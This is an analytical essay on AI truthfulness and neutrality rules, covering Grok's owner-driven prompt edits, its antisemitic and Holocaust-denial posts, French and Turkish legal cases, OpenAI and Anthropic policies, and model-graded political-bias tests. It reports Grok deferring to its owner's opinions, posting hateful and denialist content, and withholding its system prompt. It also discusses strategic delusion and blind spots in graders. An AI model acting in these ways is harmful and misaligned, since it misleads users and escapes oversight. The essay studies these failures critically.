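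The groups' most persuasive example of the danger concerns vaccines. A World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 studies and five meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, and concluded that vaccines do not cause autism. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now describes the statement that vaccines do not cause autism as "not an evidence-based claim". A chatbot that repeated the committee's conclusion would comply with the truth-seeking principle as written but contradict a federal agency. If the FTC relied on other parts of the government for its science, it could classify the correct answer as distorted.

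### One question under three rules

Suppose a user asks, "Which ethnic group defaults on loans more often, A or B, and why?" The invented records cover 1,000 borrowers from each group. In both groups, 8% of low-income borrowers default and 2% of high-income borrowers do. But 700 of the borrowers in group A have low incomes, compared with 300 in group B. The expected defaults are

group A: 700 × 8% + 300 × 2% = 56 + 6 = 62, or 6.2%

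group B: 300 × 8% + 700 × 2% = 24 + 14 = 38, or 3.8%.

The groups differ overall, but borrowers with similar incomes default equally often. The same answers would fare differently in an agency's chatbot, under the order, and in a consumer chatbot, under the FTC's proposal:

| Answer | Order 14319 | FTC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| "A, by 6.2% to 3.8%. The gap disappears when you compare people with similar incomes." | Complies | No steering |
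| "There is no difference between the groups." | Breaks the truth-seeking principle and fits the order's definition of DEI | Probably deceptive if the developer secretly trained the model to say it |
| "A, because of systemic racism." | Uses a concept the order names; these records can't confirm the cause | Probably deceptive if secretly trained, and close to the FTC's own example |
| "A, because its members are careless with money." | Breaks the truth-seeking principle, but resembles nothing on the order's list | Probably deceptive if secretly trained, but unlike any of the FTC's examples |

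The last two answers both state a cause that the records don't establish. A rule applied evenly would treat them alike, but the order and the proposal contain a specific warning against only the first.

The harder part of the question is why group A has lower incomes. If historians had shown that the law kept its members out of well-paid jobs for decades, a truthful answer would have to include that. However the chatbot worded it, that answer would resemble what the order calls systemic racism, and an official could reasonably approve or reject it.

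Colorado's new law would not apply to either chatbot, because answering a general question about default rates doesn't decide anybody's loan. It would apply to a lender that used AI to score applicants. If the system scored people by their group's average, it would give a high-income member of group A a risk of 6.2%, more than three times the true figure of 2%. Scoring by income would remove the ethnic disadvantage for that applicant and make the prediction more accurate. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* also rejects the idea that reducing bias must make a system less accurate.

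Fairness and accuracy don't always coincide. A lender that refused everyone with an 8% risk would turn down 700 people from group A and 300 from group B. To equalise those numbers, a developer might make the system understate the risk for low-income members of group A, the kind of distortion the FTC fears. SB 26-189, as the digital-rights groups describe it, doesn't require this, and existing discrimination law determines whether the unequal refusals are unlawful. If a developer adjusted the scores anyway, the lender would arguably be the deceived customer, and a prominent notice explaining the adjustment to the lender could remove the deception under the FTC's theory.

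## xAI's Grok: an owner's corrections and France's law on Holocaust denial

The digital-rights groups that accused the FTC of one-sidedness pointed to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has its own app and also replies publicly on X, Musk's social network, when a user tags it, so outsiders can watch its answers change. In 2025, some answers changed within days of a complaint from Musk or an edit to the system prompt.

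Musk describes Grok as committed to "political neutrality" and "maximally truth-seeking", according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Those are procedural standards, but Musk also objects to particular answers. An owner who has an answer changed because he disagrees with it is applying a content standard, even if it is unwritten.

### Two edits that xAI disowned

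In February 2025, X users discovered an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the change kept Grok from naming Musk when users asked who spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then at xAI, blamed an employee who had edited the prompt without asking anyone. Babuschkin added in a since-deleted post that xAI left its prompts unprotected so users could see what it was asking Grok to do. The programmer Willison quotes the post in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*.

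On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes a reply that called the claim "highly debated" and cited a group that attributes farm murders to racial motives. The reply was slanted because it presented the claim as open to debate, although a South African court had dismissed the idea as imaginary that February.

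The remarks stopped within hours, and many were deleted. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" made to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person responsible. It promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, review employees' edits before they took effect and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

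### What Musk wanted changed

In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk publicly called this objectively false, although most published counts of deaths supported Grok's answer. He accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and promised to overhaul it.

Later that month he announced a plan to use xAI's next model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then train a new model on the result. He also asked X users for "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true. The plan would move his corrections from the system prompt to the pretraining text, where they would be much harder for users to detect or undo.

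It is also partly circular. If the model doing the rewriting wrongly put the death toll of Velmar's dam disaster at 240, it would "correct" every document that gave the figure as 3,000, and its successor would be trained without the more accurate figure. In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, which applies a similar idea to a reference work that people can at least read and check.

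On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. That weekend the company added instructions to Grok's published prompt, telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they are well substantiated. According to NBC News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update*, the updated Grok still discouraged Musk from founding a new political party, citing his 55% unfavourable rating, and suggested that he reform the Republicans instead.

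A few days later, a user asked Grok what the greatest threat to Western civilisation was, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised a fix by morning. Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", a long-standing concern of Musk's, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Unlike the dispute over political violence, this question was a matter of judgement, so Musk's correction replaced one opinion with another.

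The New York Times tried to measure the overall effect of such changes. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, through xAI's programming interface, using system prompts from different dates. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

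Rerunning old prompts is a good way to isolate their effect if the underlying model stays the same. But the test left out the X posts that the public bot reads before it replies, and it measured political direction rather than accuracy. Still, the leftward shifts suggest that xAI could push Grok in a general direction without controlling the political position of each answer.

### The antisemitic posts

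On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on X, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the permission to be politically incorrect from the version of Grok then running on X.

xAI's apology, which *Groks instructies* reproduces, attributes the posts to an update of the code that prepares material for the model. For 16 hours, outdated code made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. xAI also blamed some old instructions that the code had brought back. They called for Grok to tell it like it is without fear of offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human.

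Many critics blamed the published line about politically incorrect claims. But Grok 4, which xAI released the next day, had a similar line in its prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, and it caused no comparable wave of posts. This gives xAI's explanation some support, though the comparison is imperfect because Grok 4 was a different model and people first used it mainly in the app, where it had no hostile thread to imitate.

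### Grok 4 looks up its owner

Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering a question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine, and it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before replying. When AFP asked whether humans should colonise Mars, Grok looked up Musk's latest posts and made his opinion its main answer. It also checked his latest posts for a question about the New York mayoral election, noting that they didn't mention the race, but it didn't consult his views for a question about the best type of mango.

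The system prompt did not tell Grok to do this. It called for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions but that, as a product of xAI, it should find out what the company or Musk thought. xAI then added a line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

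If that explanation is right, Musk's opinions shaped Grok's answers without anyone ordering it, but the effect on users was much the same as that of a mandate. People who asked about Mars got Musk's view, and only those who opened the record of the model's reasoning could see where it came from.

### Why one line can change so much

A language model chooses each word according to all the text in front of it, including the system prompt:

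probability of the next word = P(word | system prompt, conversation, answer so far).

The prompt therefore affects every answer, even one about baseball. Nothing in this calculation limits an instruction about South Africa to questions about South Africa. A well-trained model usually applies an instruction only where it is relevant, but it can get this wrong.

The model also has to interpret the wording. People online use "politically incorrect" for both unpopular statistics and racial slurs, and a model may have learned to associate the phrase with both. xAI's condition that such claims be "well substantiated" should have excluded the slurs, but xAI left the model to apply that condition. The effect of an instruction can also depend on text that its author never saw. An instruction to match the tone of a thread, though harmless under a post about gardening, is dangerous under one full of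 Nazi jokes. Experiments with narrow training data have shown that fine-tuning, too, can have effects far beyond the examples used.

Such faults are easy to miss in testing. Suppose a new line causes one bad reply in a thousand. A developer who tried 200 questions would have about an 82% chance of seeing no bad replies (0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). If the bot posted 100,000 replies in a day, about 100 would be bad, and X users would share screenshots of them.

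### What the published prompts leave out

xAI's publication of its prompts has helped outsiders. Techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* found that xAI and Anthropic were two of the only major developers it checked that published theirs. Anyone could compare the versions from before and after 4 July and see that xAI had encouraged politically incorrect claims. A user who disliked that could choose another chatbot, and the published history made it possible to test old prompts again.

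But Willison points out that the line about telling it like it is, which xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts, never appeared in the published history. Employees updated the public copy by hand, so it could differ from the prompt in use. The prompt also didn't mention Grok 4's habit of searching for Musk's views, and someone who read only the prompt would have expected the model to consult all sides. Published prompts also don't show how xAI fine-tuned the model or whether it rewrote any of the training text.

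Willison also relayed a report that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, refused to reveal its prompt. He later added that a display fault might explain this, and that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search. So the prompt a chatbot gives on request may not be the one it is running on.

By 2026 the controversy over Grok had moved largely from politics to sexual images. Users had it undress real people in photographs, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that it produced three million sexualised images in 11 days that January, according to *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X* (Turki, 2026). xAI has since become part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. When SpaceX filed to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode could bring regulatory and reputational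 trouble, according to Gizmodo's *'MechaHitler' Is SpaceX's Problem Now*. Some of that trouble had already begun in Paris.

### Grok and the French law

France makes Holocaust denial a crime under Article 24 bis of its 1881 press law. Parliament added the article in 1990 through the Gayssot Act, named after the Communist deputy who proposed it. The article forbids publicly contesting the existence of crimes against humanity, as defined in the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, that were committed by members of an organisation declared criminal under that charter or by someone a French or international court convicted of such crimes. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a fine of €45,000. A 2017 amendment extended the ban to denying or grossly minimising certain other atrocities, such as genocides, when a French or international court has convicted someone for them.

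This content standard doesn't require anybody to affirm anything, so a chatbot that refused to discuss Auschwitz would comply.

On 17 November 2025, Grok claimed in a French post on X that the crematoria at Auschwitz had facilities designed for disinfection against typhus with Zyklon B, a cyanide-based pesticide, "rather than mass executions". It also claimed that the cyanide residues fitted this explanation, according to Engadget's *Authorities probe Holocaust denial responses from X's Grok*. *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'* reports that the post was still visible two days later, after a million views.

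The post repeated a standard argument of Holocaust deniers, which starts from the fact that the camp used Zyklon B to kill lice in clothing, in separate rooms. But the SS also used it to murder people, as camp documents, the commandant's testimony and the accounts of surviving prisoners show. Killing lice takes a higher concentration and a longer exposure than killing humans, so one would expect heavier residues in the delousing rooms. Grok later called its post wrong and cited the evidence that the gas chambers had killed more than a million people.

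The Paris public prosecutor's office was already investigating X because of two reports in January 2025 that somebody had used its algorithm for foreign interference (Parquet de Paris, 2025). Prosecutors added the Auschwitz posts to the case in November 2025 and the sexual images in January 2026. Police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026. According to *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026), the company called the search "staged" and denied any wrongdoing, while Musk called it a "political attack". Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, did not attend voluntary interviews on 20 April.

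On 6 May, the prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges. Parquet de Paris (2026) lists nine sets of suspected offences, the last being contesting crimes against humanity, "facilitated by the artificial intelligence Grok". The prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a step towards a possible trial. If those named don't respond to a summons, the judges can issue a warrant with the same effect, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). In a book due out on 2 September, Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime section, still called for Musk to be placed under investigation (Noude, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*, 2026). The judges had apparently not done so by late August.

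The denial charge is legally awkward because French criminal law generally requires intent for a serious offence, and there is no sign that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to post those sentences. In their wording, the prosecutors treat Grok as a tool, so they would still need to find a person or company to hold responsible. Quartz (2026) reports allegations that Musk and X knew people were using Grok to produce and spread Holocaust denial. If the judges focus on knowledge, the two days X left the post up may matter more than how Grok came to write it.

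### Turkey's order

On 9 July 2025, the day after the antisemitic posts, a court in Ankara, Turkey, blocked access to some of Grok's posts on X, and prosecutors opened an investigation. The authorities said Grok had insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the country's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values. Users had been provoking the bot into vulgar replies in Turkish.

In Turkey, insulting the president can bring up to four years in prison. The offence protects a person's dignity, so a court can punish an insult without deciding whether anything in it is false. The law can be used against vulgar abuse of Erdoğan, which tells nobody anything useful, but also against true and important criticism. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* that the president's special protection was incompatible with freedom of expression.

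### Does the truth of a claim justify a mandate?

The French law protects a claim that is true and overwhelmingly documented, which makes it a better test of mandates than Turkey's order or China's ban on harming the national image. An old argument for free speech, that a forbidden opinion may turn out to be right, has little force here because there is practically no chance that Holocaust denial is true. The public therefore loses no knowledge when the law forbids it. Denial also does harm, because it accuses Jews of inventing the murder of their own families, and people have long used it to stir up hatred against them.

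The Grok case adds a practical reason for having a criminal law. xAI had asked Grok to seek the truth and substantiate its claims, but it still repeated a denier's argument to a million viewers. That procedural standard would have led to the right answer if Grok had followed it, but users could not enforce it. A criminal law lets an outside authority search offices and demand documents, at least within its own territory. US justice officials reportedly refused to help the French investigators, according to Associated Press' *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over allegations of child abuse images* (2026).

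The reply is that a state can punish denial whether or not the protected claim is true. In 2014, Russia passed a law that resembled France's and cited the same Nuremberg tribunal. It made it a crime to deny facts the tribunal had established, or to knowingly spread false information about the Soviet Union's conduct in the Second World War. Two years later, a court in Perm fined Vladimir Luzgin, a mechanic, 200,000 roubles for sharing an article which stated that Germany and the Soviet Union had jointly attacked Poland in 1939. Russia's Supreme Court upheld the conviction even though the statement was true. Soviet troops invaded Poland that September, about two weeks after the Germans.

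In 2005, the French parliament also departed from well-established facts when it required schools to teach the "positive role" of French colonial rule. The government repealed the provision the following year. Nineteen French historians responded to the growing number of laws about the past by calling for the repeal of several, including the Gayssot Act. One of them was Pierre Vidal-Naquet, whose parents died at Auschwitz and who had spent years refuting Holocaust deniers.

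Supporters can answer that the French power has limits that the Russian one lacked in practice. It depends on a court's judgment after a trial with evidence, so a minister cannot add a new truth by decree. In 2012 the Constitutional Council struck down a law that would have punished denial of genocides recognised by parliament, including the Armenian genocide. The Gayssot Act also punishes denying that the crimes happened and doesn't fix a number of victims, although French courts have applied it to gross understatements made in bad faith.

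That last limit matters for accuracy. For decades the official memorial at Auschwitz put the number of dead at four million, a Soviet estimate. Historians later established that it was about 1.1 million, and the authorities replaced the plaques. If a law had fixed the original figure, the historians who corrected it would have counted as deniers.

The fact that the Holocaust happened is therefore a good answer to the worry that banning its denial suppresses knowledge, but a poor answer to the worry about who controls the ban. France's law is defensible mainly because independent courts apply it to denial of a narrow class of crimes that other courts have already examined. This argument would not support a general power to decide what chatbots must treat as true, since most disputed questions lack a comparable record and many countries lack independent courts.

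Even the narrow law could discourage chatbot companies from allowing legitimate questions about Holocaust denial. A pupil preparing a class presentation might ask what deniers claim about the ventilation at Auschwitz and why they are wrong. A useful answer has to repeat the claim before refuting it. A company that feared prosecution over any bad sentence could make its chatbot refuse all such questions, and pupils would be more likely to find the claim on a denier's website with no refutation. French prosecutors could reduce that fear by prosecuting companies that knowingly leave denial online, but not those that promptly correct a model's isolated error.

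## OpenAI and Anthropic: written rules on contested questions

The French case over what Grok wrote about Auschwitz depends on a court deciding afterwards that the statement was criminal. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) had already proposed a general standard for false statements by AI, with specialised bodies to apply it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since written policies with some of the same aims, but each company judges its own compliance.

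### A standard against negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues start with the scale at which AI can deceive. A human liar can write one article for millions of readers or tailor a story to one listener, but a chatbot can tailor a story to each of millions of people. It could tell the truth to people who know a subject and lie to those who don't, so that the experts never notice. Penalties for people who lie often depend on intent to deceive, which is hard to attribute to a program. Strict rules might also have fewer drawbacks for AI than for people, because machines are easier to monitor and few people would defend a machine's right to lie.

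The proposal separates three properties that a system can have:

- truthful: if the system states S, then S is true
- honest: if the system states S, then it believes S
- undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but honesty alone is not enough. In Velmar, a model whose developer had removed the burial registers from the pretraining text could honestly give the death toll as 240. Evans and colleagues also warn of "strategic delusion", in which a system rewarded both for honesty and for some false statement can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. Truthfulness is also easier to test, because anyone with access to the registers can check the death toll, while testing for honesty would require a reliable way to read a model's beliefs.

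No system can avoid every error, so the proposed standard forbids only negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Judges would consider what information the system had, what AI systems at the time could understand, and how much evidence people expect in the field. They would ignore why the system made the statement. Overconfidence could also break the rule. If a death toll of about 3,000 was only 70% likely based on the registers, "3,000 people died" might be unacceptable, while "probably about 3,000" would pass.

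The developer in Velmar might argue that its model had never been given the registers. That defense should not work, because Evans and colleagues would hold developers responsible for systems that do not robustly aim to make true statements.

Evans and colleagues deliberately left a large gap in the standard. It covers only false statements and almost never requires a system to reveal anything, so a system can comply by refusing to answer or by giving a slanted answer without false statements. They also want AI to avoid misleading people with true statements, but they consider that aim too vague for an enforceable rule. As a remedy, they propose that users ask whether a trusted third party would call the last answer misleading, because a truthful system could not falsely say no. But the system could still decline to reply, and a user who suspects nothing will not ask.

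### Who would judge the judges

The proposal needs two kinds of institution. Certification bodies would assess whether a whole system was robustly truthful, partly by checking how the developer had trained it, and could do this before release. Adjudication bodies would rule on individual statements that someone had challenged. Industry or government could set up these bodies.

Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the bodies that judge whether AI statements are true and use them for propaganda or censorship. Even an honest body would make mistakes, because nobody fully knows what is true, and its rulings could entrench current opinions. Evans and colleagues therefore want the rules to target egregious untruths, let AI suggest unconventional theories, and exclude human speech. They also want adjudicators not to be strongly bound by precedent.

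China's licensing tests and Russia's draft procedure show how easily a government could take over a body that certified chatbots' truthfulness and use it to certify loyalty. Both kinds of certification need questions, reference answers and a pass mark, so the government would only have to change the answers.

The safeguards protect better against honest error than against political capture. Weak precedent would make it easier for adjudicators to correct a figure like the death toll of four million once displayed at Auschwitz, but also for a new government's appointees to overturn sound rulings. Limiting the body to egregious untruths is more useful because it leaves less to decide. The protection this offers still depends on who can appoint and dismiss the adjudicators.

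### OpenAI's default of objectivity

OpenAI writes the Model Spec, trains its models on it and judges the results, so it needs no outside body for any of these steps. The company reorganised the document around five values on 29 October 2026, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. One of them is honesty and transparency.

The new text keeps objectivity as a strong default, according to *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026). Users and developers can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what the user would like. So a user who has mentioned going to church should get the same account of a disputed tax as one who has mentioned a trade union. An earlier revision, on 18 August, clarified how a model should handle a question with a false or unsupported premise, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

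These standards are procedural, and their strength depends on their rank. OpenAI (2025) sorts instructions into five levels. Nobody can override root rules, and only OpenAI can set or change system rules. The developer's instructions come next, then the user's, and finally guidelines, which context is enough to override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

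Because objectivity is a default, a developer can switch it off. Suppose Velmar's information ministry builds a public service on an OpenAI model and instructs it to defend the official account of the dam disaster. Because the ministry is the developer, its instructions take priority over a citizen's. OpenAI's red lines, which apply to every use of its models, prohibit manipulation and the erosion of civic participation, but they would prohibit the ministry's instruction only if someone decided that giving a one-sided account amounted to either.

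OpenAI gives developers this latitude partly because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose customers to competitors. This reasoning works for a shop's chatbot, but not for one run by a ministry whose government can block the competitors.

OpenAI holds itself to a stricter rule in its own product, pledging never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. An instruction like the one in Grok's prompt that shielded Musk would break that pledge.

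A February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec instructed the model to describe significant views in proportion to their support and to take no stance on most moral questions, except that it should clearly state that actions in conflict with fundamental human rights are wrong. Few people would object to a chatbot that condemns slavery, but the exception requires somebody to decide which rights are fundamental, and OpenAI has since said that it does not want to adjudicate morality.

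### Anthropic's appeal to judgement

Anthropic's constitution addresses similar questions with fewer fixed rules. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October update widened the difference.

In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on both sides of deep disagreements. On heated political subjects, Claude should by default give balanced information in neutral language and keep its opinion to itself. It should also be able to argue for a position it doesn't hold, in terms its supporters would recognise as their own. Part of the reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards one view could affect a whole society. Evans and colleagues worried that falsehoods could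 have the same effect.

Claude's reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, as with Anthropic's example of the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, as with the shape of the Earth, Claude should say so plainly even if some people don't like it. The criterion is procedural, but the examples are small content standards, since Anthropic has already decided whether each question is contested or settled.

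Under this criterion, official bodies cannot make a question contested just by taking another position. The Chinese national standard, by contrast, counts agreement with "mainstream perception" towards accuracy. Under the constitution, Claude should report the Velmar government's denial but base its confidence about the toll on the registers.

Relying on judgement is risky because a misreading can spread. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write training data. If Claude took "contested" to mean "disputed by anyone important", it could write thousands of examples that give an official denial equal space, and later models would learn from them. Hong Kong's HKValue-Aligner carries a similar risk.

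Both companies admit that their models do not always follow their written rules. Anthropic promises to describe in its system cards how Claude's behaviour differs from what the company intends. A published policy at least lets readers tell a fault from an intended result, which was hard to do with Grok.

### Adapting ChatGPT to a country

Governments have told OpenAI that they want AI they can shape, not just a translated product. The company offers this through its OpenAI for Countries programme, and its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out the limits. In ChatGPT, an adaptation may change the language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". Under a similar rule, a user's own settings may change how ChatGPT communicates facts, but not the facts themselves.

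There is an exception for legal compliance. If a law requires ChatGPT to omit something, ChatGPT must disclose this each time, along with the type of information removed and the reason, but not the information itself. It must also identify anything added. In Velmar, it might write, "Local law requires us to leave out unofficial estimates of the death toll."

Leaving out the estimates changes the balance of facts, so OpenAI's promise that adaptation won't do this does not hold where the law requires the omission. But with the notice, the chatbot openly declines to give part of the answer, and the user learns that other estimates exist. This is much better than a silent omission, and for the same reason a determined censor would probably ban the notice too. OpenAI does not say in its post whether it would then comply or withdraw from the country.

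The disclosure rule also applies only to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow it, but does not require them to. A ministry could therefore avoid it by building its own service on an OpenAI model. OpenAI notes that users can always turn to ChatGPT for a transparent version, but this helps only in countries where they can access ChatGPT.

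OpenAI's first announced pilot, for students in Estonia, incorporates local curricula and teaching methods into ChatGPT Edu, its version for schools and universities. Beyond language and tone, a curriculum determines which events pupils study and what those events are called. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied their country in 1940, while Russian officials maintain that Estonia joined lawfully. The evidence supports the Estonian account, so the curriculum is consistent with the objectivity rule, but a curriculum that left out the crimes of its country's own army would conflict with it.

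### The death penalty and vaccines under both texts

"Should our country bring back the death penalty?" is contested under both companies' criteria. By default, both models should set out the main arguments, such as retribution, the risk of executing an innocent person and the possible deterrent effect, without choosing a side. They should not present deterrence as established, because a committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2012 that the existing studies could not show whether capital punishment raised or lowered the murder rate. If a user asks for a speech for or against the death penalty, both models should write it.

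OpenAI's 2025 exception for human rights complicates how its model should answer questions about the death penalty. The European Union regards it as a violation of the right to life, while the United States and Japan still use it. The model would have to call executions wrong if OpenAI adopted the European list of rights, but would stay neutral if the list were shorter. The same instruction would therefore produce different answers depending on a list that the user has not seen.

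An official source can depart from the evidence, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has done on whether vaccines cause autism. Asked that question, Claude should answer no. It could add that the agency takes another position, but it should not become less certain for that reason alone.

OpenAI's model should reach the same answer, because the scientific support is so one-sided. But the 2025 text relied on the idea of reliable sources, and health agencies usually rank near the top of those. A model that ranked sources by their official standing might give the agency's statement too much weight. Anthropic's explicit warning that official bodies can be wrong is the better rule for this case. It is also harder to follow, because the model has to recognise the rare occasions when the agency is mistaken without siding with every critic of official medicine.

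### How the companies score even-handedness

Each company has published a test of political bias. Fortune (2025) connected Anthropic's test to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI", and US agencies can now ask vendors for such results. The two tests work differently:

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 500 prompts on 100 topics | 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics |
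| Variation | Five versions per topic, from emotionally left-wing through neutral to emotionally right-wing | The same task requested from the left and from the right |
| Faults counted | Personal opinions, one-sided coverage, amplifying the user's anger, dismissing the user's view, refusals | Unequal help for the two sides; opposing views and refusals scored separately |
| Grader | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

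In Anthropic's test, one prompt might ask for an essay arguing that the rich should pay more tax, and the paired prompt might ask for one arguing that they should pay less. The grader reads both answers together. The pair fails if one answer is a polished essay and the other is three half-hearted paragraphs with a warning, even if each would look acceptable alone.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness and Claude Opus 4.1 95%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, Anthropic reported 95% and 96% for its latest models, according to Tokenfeed.

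A model can have a high average score and still be one-sided on particular topics. Anthropic uses nine kinds of task, such as essays and jokes, so each of the 150 topics has about nine pairs. A model that treated the two sides unequally in every task on seven topics would fail 63 of the 1,350 pairs and still score about 95%. If those topics included abortion and immigration, many users would reasonably call the model biased.

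OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. Most people ask ChatGPT about homework, recipes or code, which keeps that figure low. If one answer in a hundred were about politics, 0.01% of all answers would equal 1% of the political ones.

*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* criticises OpenAI for never defining "bias" and argues that its test mostly measures ChatGPT's manner, such as whether it expresses opinions or echoes a user's anger. The criticism is largely right. A model could describe both sides of a dispute calmly and at equal length and still get the facts wrong. Neither test would reliably catch such errors or the reluctance of some American models to criticise foreign governments.

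### Can a model mark its own answers?

In both tests, the company used its own model to grade its models' answers. Anthropic's results show little sign of favouritism, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored Gemini and Grok above itself. Anthropic also repeated the grading with other models. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the cases, compared with 85% agreement between two human graders.

Agreement between graders doesn't show that they are right. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may share assumptions about which words are neutral. Suppose a model gives 80 slanted answers out of 1,000, and the grader misses half of them because it shares the model's assumptions. The model will score 96% when it should have scored 92%. A second grader trained on similar text might miss the same 40 answers and give the same score.

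A fairer test would add human graders who openly hold opposing views, and count an answer as balanced only if both sides accept it. These graders would disagree more often than the models do, and their disagreements would show which answers need attention. A model can still grade most of the answers, since it would be too expensive for people to read every one after each update. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so a critic can rerun the test with a different grader.

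### Neutrality as a matter of degree

The deeper objection is that such tests try to measure neutrality, which cannot exist. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) accept much of this objection in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. The midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, and the idea of neutrality already favours values such as tolerance. Saying nothing tends to help the stronger side, as silence about the dam would help Velmar's government. Training text and human ratings also contain biases. Because models answer with some randomness, a model that was balanced on average could still give a slanted reply.

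*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and thought neutrality of effect impossible. For example, an accurate answer about the dam will probably lose the government support, even if the writer had no wish to harm it and followed the same procedure as for any other disaster. A company can sensibly promise neutrality of procedure and aim, but it can't promise that its answers will help all parties equally.

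Fisher and colleagues reply, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, that neutrality comes in degrees. They describe eight ways to approximate it, each with a drawback. Refusing to answer takes no side but leaves the user without help. Presenting every reasonable view is more informative, but it makes answers long and can make weak claims seem more credible than they are. A model can also label its own bias, or give all users the same answer whatever their politics, as OpenAI's ban on guessing a user's views requires. The last approach relies on many models with different leanings. A state rules out this approach if it makes every chatbot pass the same political test, whatever the test contains.

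*Embracing Contradiction* reports that Fisher and colleagues tried their framework on nine models with 7,314 political queries. Refusals scored 100% for safety but poorly for usefulness, so no single technique was best on every measure. But the trade-off could be measured, which is evidence against the view that all attempts at neutrality are equally arbitrary.

Someone still has to decide which questions are contested. A company will create false balance if it treats a settled question as contested, and will take a side if it does the reverse. Testing a model with paired prompts can't settle which questions are contested, because whoever chooses the pairs has already decided that both requests deserve equal treatment. If a test paired "Explain why vaccines cause autism" with "Explain why they don't", the model that treated the two requests more equally would score higher but be the worse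 model.

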